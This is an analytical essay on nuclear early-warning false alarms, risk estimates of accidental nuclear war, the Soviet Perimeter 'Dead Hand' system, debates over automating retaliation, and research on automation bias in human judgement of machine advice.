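The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 seems to have come from sunlight reflected off high clouds. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, set off a siren and lit a red screen with the words "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at about even. He reported a malfunction but could not be sure of it until some 20 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived. He also doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and the software included no such assumption about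 what an attack would look like.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes before concluding that it was heading away from Russia. Barrett and colleagues regard this as the only known case in which an early-warning alarm led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

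These cases show that people can catch very different mistakes, but they may give too favourable a picture of human checking. All five happened outside an acute crisis between the superpowers, although relations were very bad in 1983. During such a crisis, the people checking an alarm would have thought a real attack more likely from the start. The historical record is also incomplete. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but experts disagree about how close many of them came.

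### A lower standard of evidence in a crisis

In a crisis, American procedure once raised the assumed probability of an attack almost automatically, before any sensor detected one. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, who said NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Strategic intelligence meant the general assessment of whether the enemy was likely to attack. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning, so if intelligence already considered an attack likely, a detection by either satellites or radar was sufficient.

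In the example, the probability of an attack is 91 per cent with a high prior and one alarm, but only 50 per cent with a low prior and two alarms, so it can make sense to accept a single alarm when the prior is high. But this means the rule stops requiring a second sensor when people are most frightened. The same events may frighten intelligence officers and make sensor operators nervous, in which case the two sources are not independent.

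NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, so in a nuclear crisis it treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A power failure or software crash that engineers would routinely fix in peacetime could therefore help confirm a warning. Barrett and colleagues report a somewhat similar Russian approach, in which an attack on key parts of the warning or command system could itself count as the start of a first strike.

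### Estimates of war by mistake

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from the record of false alarms, usually by probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method estimates the risk of a disaster that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would carry about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. This estimate assumes that the superpowers have adopted launch on warning, which Wallace et al. thought both believed they would have to do in a serious crisis. The figure is not the probability of war, because it doesn't account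 for how often such crises happen or how likely a leader is to refuse to launch.

Barrett and colleagues added those two factors. They estimated that the chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia was most likely 2 per cent a year, and at most 6 per cent, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They took the frequency of false alarms from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 alarms a year led to a first conference of officers and either none or two led to a more serious threat assessment. They assumed that Russia's system works much like the American one.

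Time enters the model through the chance that officers fail to explain an alarm before the deadline. If they need *y* minutes on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is:

P(unexplained) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. If a leader had 20 minutes to decide, about 0.3 per cent of alarms would remain unexplained. The best guess for an American president who faces a submarine attack and relies on one kind of sensor is 3.25 minutes, which would leave about 40 per cent unexplained. One more minute would reduce this to 30 per cent. In the model, an unexplained alarm during a crisis is serious enough to put a launch decision before the leader.

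The median estimate of the chance of war from a false alarm was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. It also fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent in a separate test in which both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. This gave leaders more time to decide without changing the number of alarms.

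The least certain input is the probability that a leader would launch in response to an alarm. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, they started from the same assumption and updated it with a single case, Russia's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowered the average to one third. Few people would think a leader had a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war over an unexpected alarm in a calm period. In the model, the risk from calm periods is proportional to this figure, so replacing one third with one thirtieth would cut that part of the risk to a tenth.

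Other errors could run in the opposite direction. The model leaves out many ways warning systems might fail, and its false-alarm counts were three decades old when the paper appeared. NORAD stopped publishing such counts in the mid-1980s.

The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war so far does not establish how likely one is. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one give statistical grounds for rejecting only estimates above about 8 per cent a year. Even at a risk of 2 per cent a year, there would be a 47 per cent chance of no such war in 37 years. Martin Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year, but his estimate covers all causes, so it does not independently confirm the figure for false alarms. A RAND report found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

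The estimates are most useful for comparing the effects of different changes. They suggest that more time to explain an alarm could reduce the risk substantially, but they are too uncertain to show whether the yearly risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000.

### What machine learning could improve

Machine learning could reduce both kinds of error at once if it separates missiles from other objects better than older software does. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could find patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest it is broken.

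In the example, reducing false alarms from one in 100,000 hours to one in a million, with no loss of detection, would make satellite alarms far rarer. It would also raise the probability that an alarm signals a real attack from 0.1 to 1 per cent in peacetime and from 91 to 99 per cent in a crisis.

Earlier detection would also help if officers spent the extra time on checks. If an alarm takes an average of 3.5 minutes to explain, 75 per cent of false alarms are still unexplained when a leader acts after one minute. Waiting four minutes reduces this to 32 per cent. Faster software may shorten *y* as well as the time before the first alert.

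### What training data cannot supply

A low false-alarm rate is hard to prove for a new detector. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once per 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without one. They can test software faster on old recordings, but these contain few coincidences like the one between sunlight, clouds and a satellite's position that caused a false alarm in 1983. Retraining the software also changes the detector somewhat, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

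Proving the detection rate is harder still. To show with the same confidence that it detects 99 per cent of attacks, the software would have to face about 300 real ones without a miss. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rockets, but not of hundreds of missiles leaving their silos while the enemy attacks the sensors. Simulations would have to fill the gap, and they reflect what their designers expect an attack to look like. Software trained to do well on them may still fail when an enemy does something else.

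Unfamiliar inputs also cause trouble for older software. Horowitz and colleagues cite eight American F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line in 2007. A software fault that ordinary flying had not exposed shut down their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications. Machine learning makes this worse because engineers often cannot trace an error to a written rule, and the system may report high confidence in an answer about something it has never encountered.

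An enemy can also look for such weaknesses. Specially prepared data could mislead a defender's warning software, just as it could mislead an attacker's tracking software, and false training data can teach the warning software the wrong pattern. An attacker would want the software to miss a real launch, while a third party hoping to provoke a war would want it to report a false one. If the defender lowers the threshold for reporting a launch to avoid missing a real attack, the third party can cause a false alarm more easily.

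Horowitz doubts that armed forces would ignore these risks, because they test their systems strictly and have good reason to keep control of nuclear weapons. People make errors too, as the exercise data on NORAD's screens showed, and software might prevent some of them. But he warns that a country that trusted its detector completely might cut or remove its watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. Agahi adds that detecting a launch does not establish its meaning, which depends on the political and military situation. Even a perfect detector would have reported the 1995 rocket, because the launch was real.

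### Two imperfect warning systems

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling modelled two states that both have imperfect warning systems. Each state chooses how sensitive to make its system. Greater sensitivity raises both *R*, the chance that the system identifies a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and *B*, the chance that a false alarm makes the state attack by mistake. Each state also has a fixed chance *A* of attacking for some other reason, such as irrationality.

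As in his simpler game, the payoffs are 1 for peace, 0.5 for surprising the enemy, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being surprised. In this example, *A* is 10 per cent. A state can turn its warning system off, which makes *R* and *B* both zero, or on, which makes *R* 80 per cent and *B* 3 per cent. The average payoffs are as follows, with the first state's listed first.

| | Second state: off | Second state: on |
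|---|---|---|
| First state: off | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.83 |
| First state: on | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.76 |

Each state does better with its system on, whatever the other does. But both do worse when both systems are on than when both are off, and the chance that at least one state attacks rises from 19 to 24 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state protects itself from surprise while the other bears part of the danger from that state's false alarms.

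Schelling did not conclude that states should always switch off their warning systems. If a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace, a state with its system off would invite a deliberate attack, and it would have to accept some risk of false alarms to prevent one. The model also assumes that a false alarm leads to an attack. A state that can ride out an attack may turn its system on and still wait after an alarm, which removes much of *B*.

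Schelling then let each state adjust its sensitivity to what it observed of the other. Suppose each responds to a rise of one percentage point in the other's *B* by raising its own by half a point. A fault that adds one point to the first state's *B* then raises it by 1.33 points in total once both states have finished adjusting. If each responds with 0.9 of a point, the total is 5.3. If the product of the two response rates is 1 or more, the adjustments never settle down, and Schelling called such a system explosive.

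When an enemy improves its warning system, a state may respond by making its own system more sensitive, but it also has a reason to be more careful. The enemy is now harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences. Which effect is stronger depends on how many more false alarms the enemy accepts in exchange for better warning.

An agreement to reduce sensitivity would be difficult to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how long a leader will wait to be sure, and nobody can inspect that in advance. In a machine-learning system, it depends partly on a threshold or training data that someone could change overnight. The remaining option is Schelling's earlier suggestion of paying to improve the enemy's alert system. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has published a similar recommendation, that the United States consider helping to fill gaps in Russia's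 early warning so that Russian leaders can tell when no attack is coming.

### Precautions that look like preparations

A government that doubts a warning may raise the readiness of its forces while it checks. According to an account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the other side could detect the change and take its own precautions, which the first government could then see as confirmation that the false alarm was real.

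The danger is that each country's software counts the other's reaction to its own precautions as new evidence of an attack. Suppose neither country A nor country B intends to attack, and each starts by putting the chance that the other will at 1 in 10,000. Each has software that treats a precaution by the other, such as dispersing missile launchers, as 20 times as likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. A has a false alarm and disperses its launchers. B's estimate rises to 0.2 per cent, so B takes a precaution of its own, and A responds with another. As the exchange continues, B's estimate rises to about 4 per cent after A's second precaution, 44 per cent after the third and 94 per cent after the fourth.

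The calculation is wrong because A's last three precautions were responses to B's. Suppose a peaceful A would respond to B's moves 80 per cent of the time and an A preparing to attack would always do so. Each response is only 1.25 times as likely if an attack is coming. Only A's first move should raise the odds by the full factor of 20, and B's final estimate should be about 0.4 per cent. To calculate this correctly, B's software would have to account for what A had seen and how A normally reacts, which B may not know.

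People can make the same mistake, but they usually make it more slowly. The sequence has seven moves, four by A and three by B. If staffs need half an hour to notice and answer each move, the six replies take three hours, long enough for the two leaders to talk. If software answers each move within a minute, the replies take at most six minutes. Horowitz and colleagues call such a system tightly coupled, because one action leads directly to another with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in. Having a person approve each step separately may not help much, since every step can look like a sensible reply to the one before.

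No known false alarm has set off a complete sequence of this kind. American forces raised their readiness in 1979 and 1980 without any publicly known Soviet response on the same scale. Software also cannot eliminate the time it takes to move launchers and prepare bombers, so six minutes is realistic only for precautions that a computer can order and a sensor can detect almost at once, such as changes in radar activity or communications.

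Discovering that an alarm was false may not end the danger. Schelling pointed out that two states on extraordinary alert may deter each other, but each is also well placed to attack if the other relaxes first. They would have to stand down together, and until they did, their warning systems would be monitoring forces ready for war.

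## Automatic retaliation as a deterrent threat

A government that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating has less to fear from false alarms, but it can retaliate only if someone with authority survives and still wants to. An attacker may doubt both. A successful decapitation would leave no leaders to decide, and in the game played in turns, the victim's leaders gained nothing by retaliating once the attack was over. Automatic retaliation could remove both doubts by having a system launch missiles, or release the authority to launch them, when set conditions are met, without a new decision by the leader.

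### Reluctant leaders and dead leaders

Suppose an attacker thinks the enemy's leaders have a 20 per cent chance of surviving a first strike and, if they survive, an even chance of retaliating, so the chance of retaliation is 10 per cent. In the earlier game, a surprise attack stopped being worthwhile at one in seven, or about 14 per cent, so this attacker would strike. Now suppose the victim has a backup that fires only if the leaders are dead and works 90 per cent of the time. The chance of retaliation rises to 82 per cent. A system that fired whether or not the leaders were alive would raise it to 90 per cent.

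The backup leaves living leaders as reluctant to retaliate as before, so an attacker faces a 90 per cent chance of retaliation if he kills them and a 50 per cent chance if he spares them. He therefore has a reason to leave alive the people who could negotiate an end to the war.

Only a fully automatic system addresses human reluctance to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that computers do not factor in whether a launch would be irrational or ruinous unless someone has programmed them to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

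How much automation adds to the credibility of a threat to retaliate depends on how reluctant people would be to carry it out. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a website on nuclear policy, argued that a threat to answer a strategic nuclear attack in kind is fairly easy to believe, because vengeance alone is a powerful motive. A threat to answer a conventional attack with strategic nuclear weapons is harder to believe. If so, a state that fears a nuclear first strike needs automation mainly in case the strike kills its leaders, and the added credibility would matter more to a state making nuclear threats for other purposes.

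### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised a system of this kind, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, in the 1970s. Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a sequence that people start. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the unlock codes, without which lower ranks normally cannot launch missiles. After that, the bunker can function on its own.

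The system's equipment registers any break in communications with the general staff and detects nearby nuclear explosions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system uses a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checks whether it still has a link to the leadership. If it has no link, it treats the leaders as dead.

The bunker then assembles a launch order with unlock codes and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites, in silos or on mobile launchers, record the order and launch themselves. For about 30 minutes they fly over the country's missile fields and broadcast the order by radio, so damage to cables and ground stations does not block it. In Blair's account, the nuclear missiles then fire without action by their local crews.

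The Soviet Union tested the chain on 13 November 1984. A command rocket relayed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable.

### What the accounts dispute

The most important disagreement is over how much Perimeter left to people. Blair says a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and everything else was totally automated. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. An official who can refuse may catch an error, as Petrov did in 1983. But he may also refuse after a real attack, so retaliation is still in doubt, though it now depends on a different person.

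Accounts also differ on the trigger. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American advocates of a similar system, mention only the loss of contact between the leadership and the forces. A design that also had to detect nuclear explosions before retaliating would be much safer if false detections and accidental losses of contact were independent, as with satellite and radar errors.

Accounts of the system's history also differ. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* identifies the command rocket in the 1984 test as the 15A11, while Blair says it was an SS-20. It says combat duty began in January 1985 and a modernised version served from December 1990 until June 1995. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept the system on combat alert at all times. More recently, the retired general Viktor Yesin, quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy, said Perimeter was still functioning and Russia had improved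 it.

### A reason to wait

A backup that guarantees retaliation can make its owner slower to launch. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* relays a *Wired* account in which two Soviet veterans, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis and was never a traditional doomsday machine. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. The country would retaliate without him if the attack was real, and nothing would happen if the warning was false. Like a force that can launch quickly, a backup reduces what a leader loses by waiting, so he should demand stronger evidence of an attack before he launches.

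This reassurance is limited, however, because Yesin said Russia would have few weapons left by the time Perimeter operates. It could launch only those that had survived the first strike. Perimeter protects the order to retaliate but not the missiles. If a state would keep 15 of its 100 warheads after an attack, its leaders could be certain of firing those 15 and still feel strong pressure to fire all 100 on warning. The backup therefore relieves the most pressure when a state's submarines or mobile launchers are safe but its leaders are not.

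This benefit does not require full automation. The leader is calmer because he knows that someone or something will retaliate after his death, and a protected officer with the right codes might reassure him almost as well. Blair reports that American commanders traditionally had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) likewise say in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation carries the risk that an officer will use the authority when he should not.

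### Why a secret device deters nobody

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it when an American general sends his bombers. The real Soviet Union also kept its retaliation system, Perimeter, secret at first. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Perimeter came online in 1985 and had been an open secret since 1993. For most of the years in between, an American planner who did not know of the system would have judged a decapitating strike as if it did not exist.

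Perimeter's other purpose, allowing Soviet leaders who knew of it to be patient about launching, did not depend on Washington knowing about the system. Secrecy removed only the deterrent effect, and it kept the United States from studying the system for weaknesses.

An announcement can deter an enemy who is not fully convinced by it. If a strike is sure to kill the leaders and the backup works 90 per cent of the time, an attacker with the payoffs above should hold back once he thinks there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the system exists and is on. But a government that gains from being believed has a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that states are very unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a flaw in it, and that leaders dislike giving up control, so outsiders may assume that a claim of automation is false.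 A public test helps by showing that command rockets fly and missiles respond to their signals, though it cannot show that nobody has kept a way to stop the missiles. It also helps if a leader stakes his reputation on the claim, and foreign intelligence services may find evidence of their own.

A state may reasonably want an off switch for automatic retaliation, but having one weakens its commitment to retaliate, because its leader could be persuaded or frightened into using it during a crisis. This matters less if the system is only a backup in case a strike kills the leadership, because the people who could switch it off would be dead.

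### The case for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American dead hand in 2019, arguing that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They renewed the proposal in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's growing arsenal. They write that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning of an attack and choose a response, possibly while moving to a bunker or an aircraft. The president would also lack practice, since presidents do not take part in the regular exercises.

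The proposed remedy is to make the decision in peacetime. After taking office, the president would study possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each, and officials would enter the choices into the system. In manual mode, software would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so.

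Lowther and McGiffin oppose giving the decision to a general artificial intelligence. They model their design on software for autonomous naval vessels, in which AI interprets sensor data while people plan the high-level decisions in advance. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same result for each assessment, and a human would step in if any result differed.

On Blair's account, Perimeter required nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact. In its automatic mode, the proposed American system could act when it detected incoming weapons, before any had landed and while the president was still alive. It would therefore automate launch on warning, which would expose it to false alarms, and it would not give the president the reason to wait that Perimeter gave the Soviet leader.

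The unanimity rule would prevent some false alarms, though fewer if the algorithms share training data. But if three independent algorithms each detect 99 per cent of attacks, all three will agree on only about 97 per cent. By deceiving just one algorithm, an enemy could return the decision to people his attack might be about to kill.

Responses chosen in peacetime may also fail to fit the attack that occurs. A president who had planned for a large Russian attack and a small North Korean one might want neither response to a few missiles of uncertain origin. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it may seem implausible that a president would select responses in advance, but answer that nobody has enough experience to know. Much of what they want, such as faster warning and presidents who take part in exercises, does not depend on the automatic mode.

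Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the dangers of malfunction, hacking and automation bias are too great for any NATO country to accept. They cite the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. For nuclear states in general, they consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against automated threats. Such forces would do more to address Lowther and McGiffin's worry about the survival of weapons than their worry about the president, because more submarines would not protect the president. Surviving deputies and commanders with clear authority would address that second worry more directly.

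### Testing an automated threat on members of Parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz also asked whether automation makes coercive nuclear threats more persuasive. In their hypothetical crisis, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

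In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer would have the final say. Respondents read in both versions that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they also read that the system was on. They then estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO acted, and said whether Britain should take part.

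The first study, in September 2023, used 800 British citizens. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 and dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because those sentences might have exaggerated the contrast. A third, in October 2024, gave this milder wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each member saw both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
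|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported defying Putin, depending on the version they read.

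The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under either threat but were less willing to defy the automated one. This is puzzling because someone who compared average losses would treat equal probabilities alike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, with which nobody can bargain, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Members may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something unprecedented.

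The first public study found that an automated nuclear threat did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, compared with an ordinary nuclear threat. Both had less room to rise because the ordinary threat had already alarmed people. The 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear use. Compared with that vague threat, the automated threat made the public more hostile, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. So a state that automates its threats may provoke rearmament, but perhaps not much more than it would with an ordinary nuclear threat.

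In the 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz restrict the credibility advantage to a "limited set of circumstances". Their respondents faced an explicit threat in an acute crisis and knew from their own intelligence services that it was real. A real government would first have to decide whether the machine existed, and convincing it of that is the hardest part for the state making the threat. The scenario also involved a response to conventional weapons, so it doesn't show whether automation would help deter a nuclear first strike, where the threat to retaliate is already easier to believe.

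### How safe the machine would have to be

A state that automates retaliation accepts some risk of accidental launch in return for a lower risk of deliberate attack. The total risk falls only if:

cut in annual probability of deliberate attack > added annual probability of accidental launch

Suppose the annual probability of a deliberate attack is 0.1 per cent and automation would halve it. These figures are invented, but they favour automation, since few devices would prevent half of all attacks. Automation would reduce the total risk only if the probability of an accidental launch stayed below 0.05 per cent a year, or one launch in 2,000 years. At exactly that rate, the chance of *n* years without an accident is 0.9995^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent after about 6,000 years. Engineers would therefore need about 6,000 accident-free years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system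 was safe enough.

Running 100 copies, disconnected from any missiles, could shorten the 6,000-year wait to 60 years. But the copies would share the same design errors, and they would operate during a nuclear crisis only if one happened to occur in that time. A system that is on only in crises needs evidence from crises. If a crisis comes once in 50 years, in line with the 2 per cent a year that Barrett and colleagues thought most likely, 6,000 years would contain about 120 of them. The system could cause a false launch in no more than one crisis out of 40.

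Whether a system is likely to meet that limit depends heavily on its design. If a system that requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact fails in one crisis out of 1,000, it adds only 0.002 per cent a year to the risk. If a system that fires on warning alone fails in one crisis out of 20, it adds 0.1 per cent, twice what it prevents. Nobody knows the true failure rates. Blair said the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know, but thought it clearly increased in a nuclear crisis, when the state would rely on the system most.

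The benefit is just as hard to measure. If the risk of a deliberate attack were 0.1 per cent a year, an attack would come on average once in 1,000 years, so no government could observe that the risk had halved. It would have to accept the benefit based on a theory about its enemy.

Fear of an accidental launch would normally give an opponent a reason to strike first, but the opponent gains little by striking a state whose automatic system will retaliate anyway. This changes if the opponent thinks it can disable the system, for instance by hacking it. A system that seems both accident-prone and easy to disable would give the opponent a motive to attack and some hope of success.

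### Which states would automate

Automation looks better to a state that expects to be attacked. A government that puts the chance of a decapitating strike at 2 per cent a year, and thinks a machine would halve it, could tolerate an accident rate of up to 1 per cent a year. That is 20 times the limit in the previous example, but proving that the machine meets it would still take about 300 years. The government would have to automate without proof or not at all. People in other countries who could be killed by an accidental launch would have no say in the choice.

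This reasoning supports Horowitz's hypothesis that the states least sure of their second-strike capability will take the greatest risks with AI, including uses that could let a war escalate at machine speed. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than states with secure forces. He also suggests that Russia may be interested in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. US officials have shown much less enthusiasm for such systems.

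Whether states are more likely to automate retaliation when they lack confidence in their second strike is, according to Horowitz, an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. The best historical case is Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, but it fits only if second-strike confidence means confidence that command would survive as well as weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and many submarines when it built Perimeter, but its leaders doubted that anyone would be left to give the order.

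The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might disobey a launch order, and automation reduces the number of people needed to carry it out. Horowitz also thinks the danger is greatest when a technology is new and users trust it too much. A vulnerable autocracy that adopted AI early would meet all three conditions.

A state might also automate for reasons that have little to do with surviving a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a state that is losing a conventional war and gambles on an automated threat to rescue its position. It could be tempted to do this even if its missiles were safe, so helping it feel secure against attack, or persuading it that its submarines are invulnerable, would not remove the temptation.

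### Whether any government would delegate

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. Opponents could manipulate the machine's data, and there are no nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for human involvement, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. The commentary grants that governments may change or ignore laws and that technology may improve. Its main argument is political, that leaders are confident in their own judgement and would never give up the most important decision of their lives.

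It adds that proposing such a system could end a leader's career in a democracy. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. The armed forces also have little need for the technology. They want AI to find moving targets quickly in conventional wars, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

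That last piece of evidence is weaker than its size suggests, since a government would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear project. The political argument is strong against a machine that replaces or overrules a living leader, but much weaker against one that acts after his death. A leader who activates a system like Perimeter keeps the decision to launch for as long as he can make it, and his instructions can still be carried out if an enemy kills him. An autocrat who refuses to share power may also distrust his officers, and he might well prefer a machine that follows his instructions to a general who inherits his authority.

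The commentary also treats automatic retaliation as militarily unnecessary for every country, but the need varies with the threat. Automatic retaliation adds little for a president with submarines at sea and a clear line of successors, but it adds more for a leader who lacks both and expects an enemy to kill him and his deputies in the first minutes of a war. Soviet leaders funded such a system even though their forces were far larger than North Korea's.

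## How people judge AI advice and how language models act in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a leader can keep this control and still contribute little judgement if software has already assessed the warning, drafted the options and recommended one.

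### Authority without judgement

A person who reviews a machine's warnings makes them more reliable only by rejecting false ones more often than true ones. Suppose one officer rejects 60 per cent of false warnings and 5 per cent of true ones. His approval multiplies the odds that a warning is true by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If another officer with the same rank and the same right to refuse rejects 5 per cent of both, his approval leaves the odds unchanged.

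Automation bias makes an officer less likely to reject a false warning. So does time pressure, because an officer with thirty seconds cannot ask for the raw radar data. If the software lists four retaliatory strikes but leaves out the option of waiting for another sensor, a leader may choose among the four and never think of waiting. An officer also needs independent evidence to dispute a warning, such as the separate sensor readings that showed the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false.

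Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The operators' organisation had made using the automated settings standard practice. Besides trusting machines too much, people sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

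A reliable machine can make its users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Nuclear warning software might run for years without a serious error, so its operators could be least ready to question it when it made one.

Software can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Using a targeting program called the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. That was conventional targeting, but a nuclear staff cut in the same proportion would lose most of the people who might have caught an error.

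### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people follow advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They played five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after their first answer and could change it. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

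Respondents changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so it should have contradicted the respondent about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the estimate for the top of the scale is based on few people. Three quarters of respondents scored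 below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

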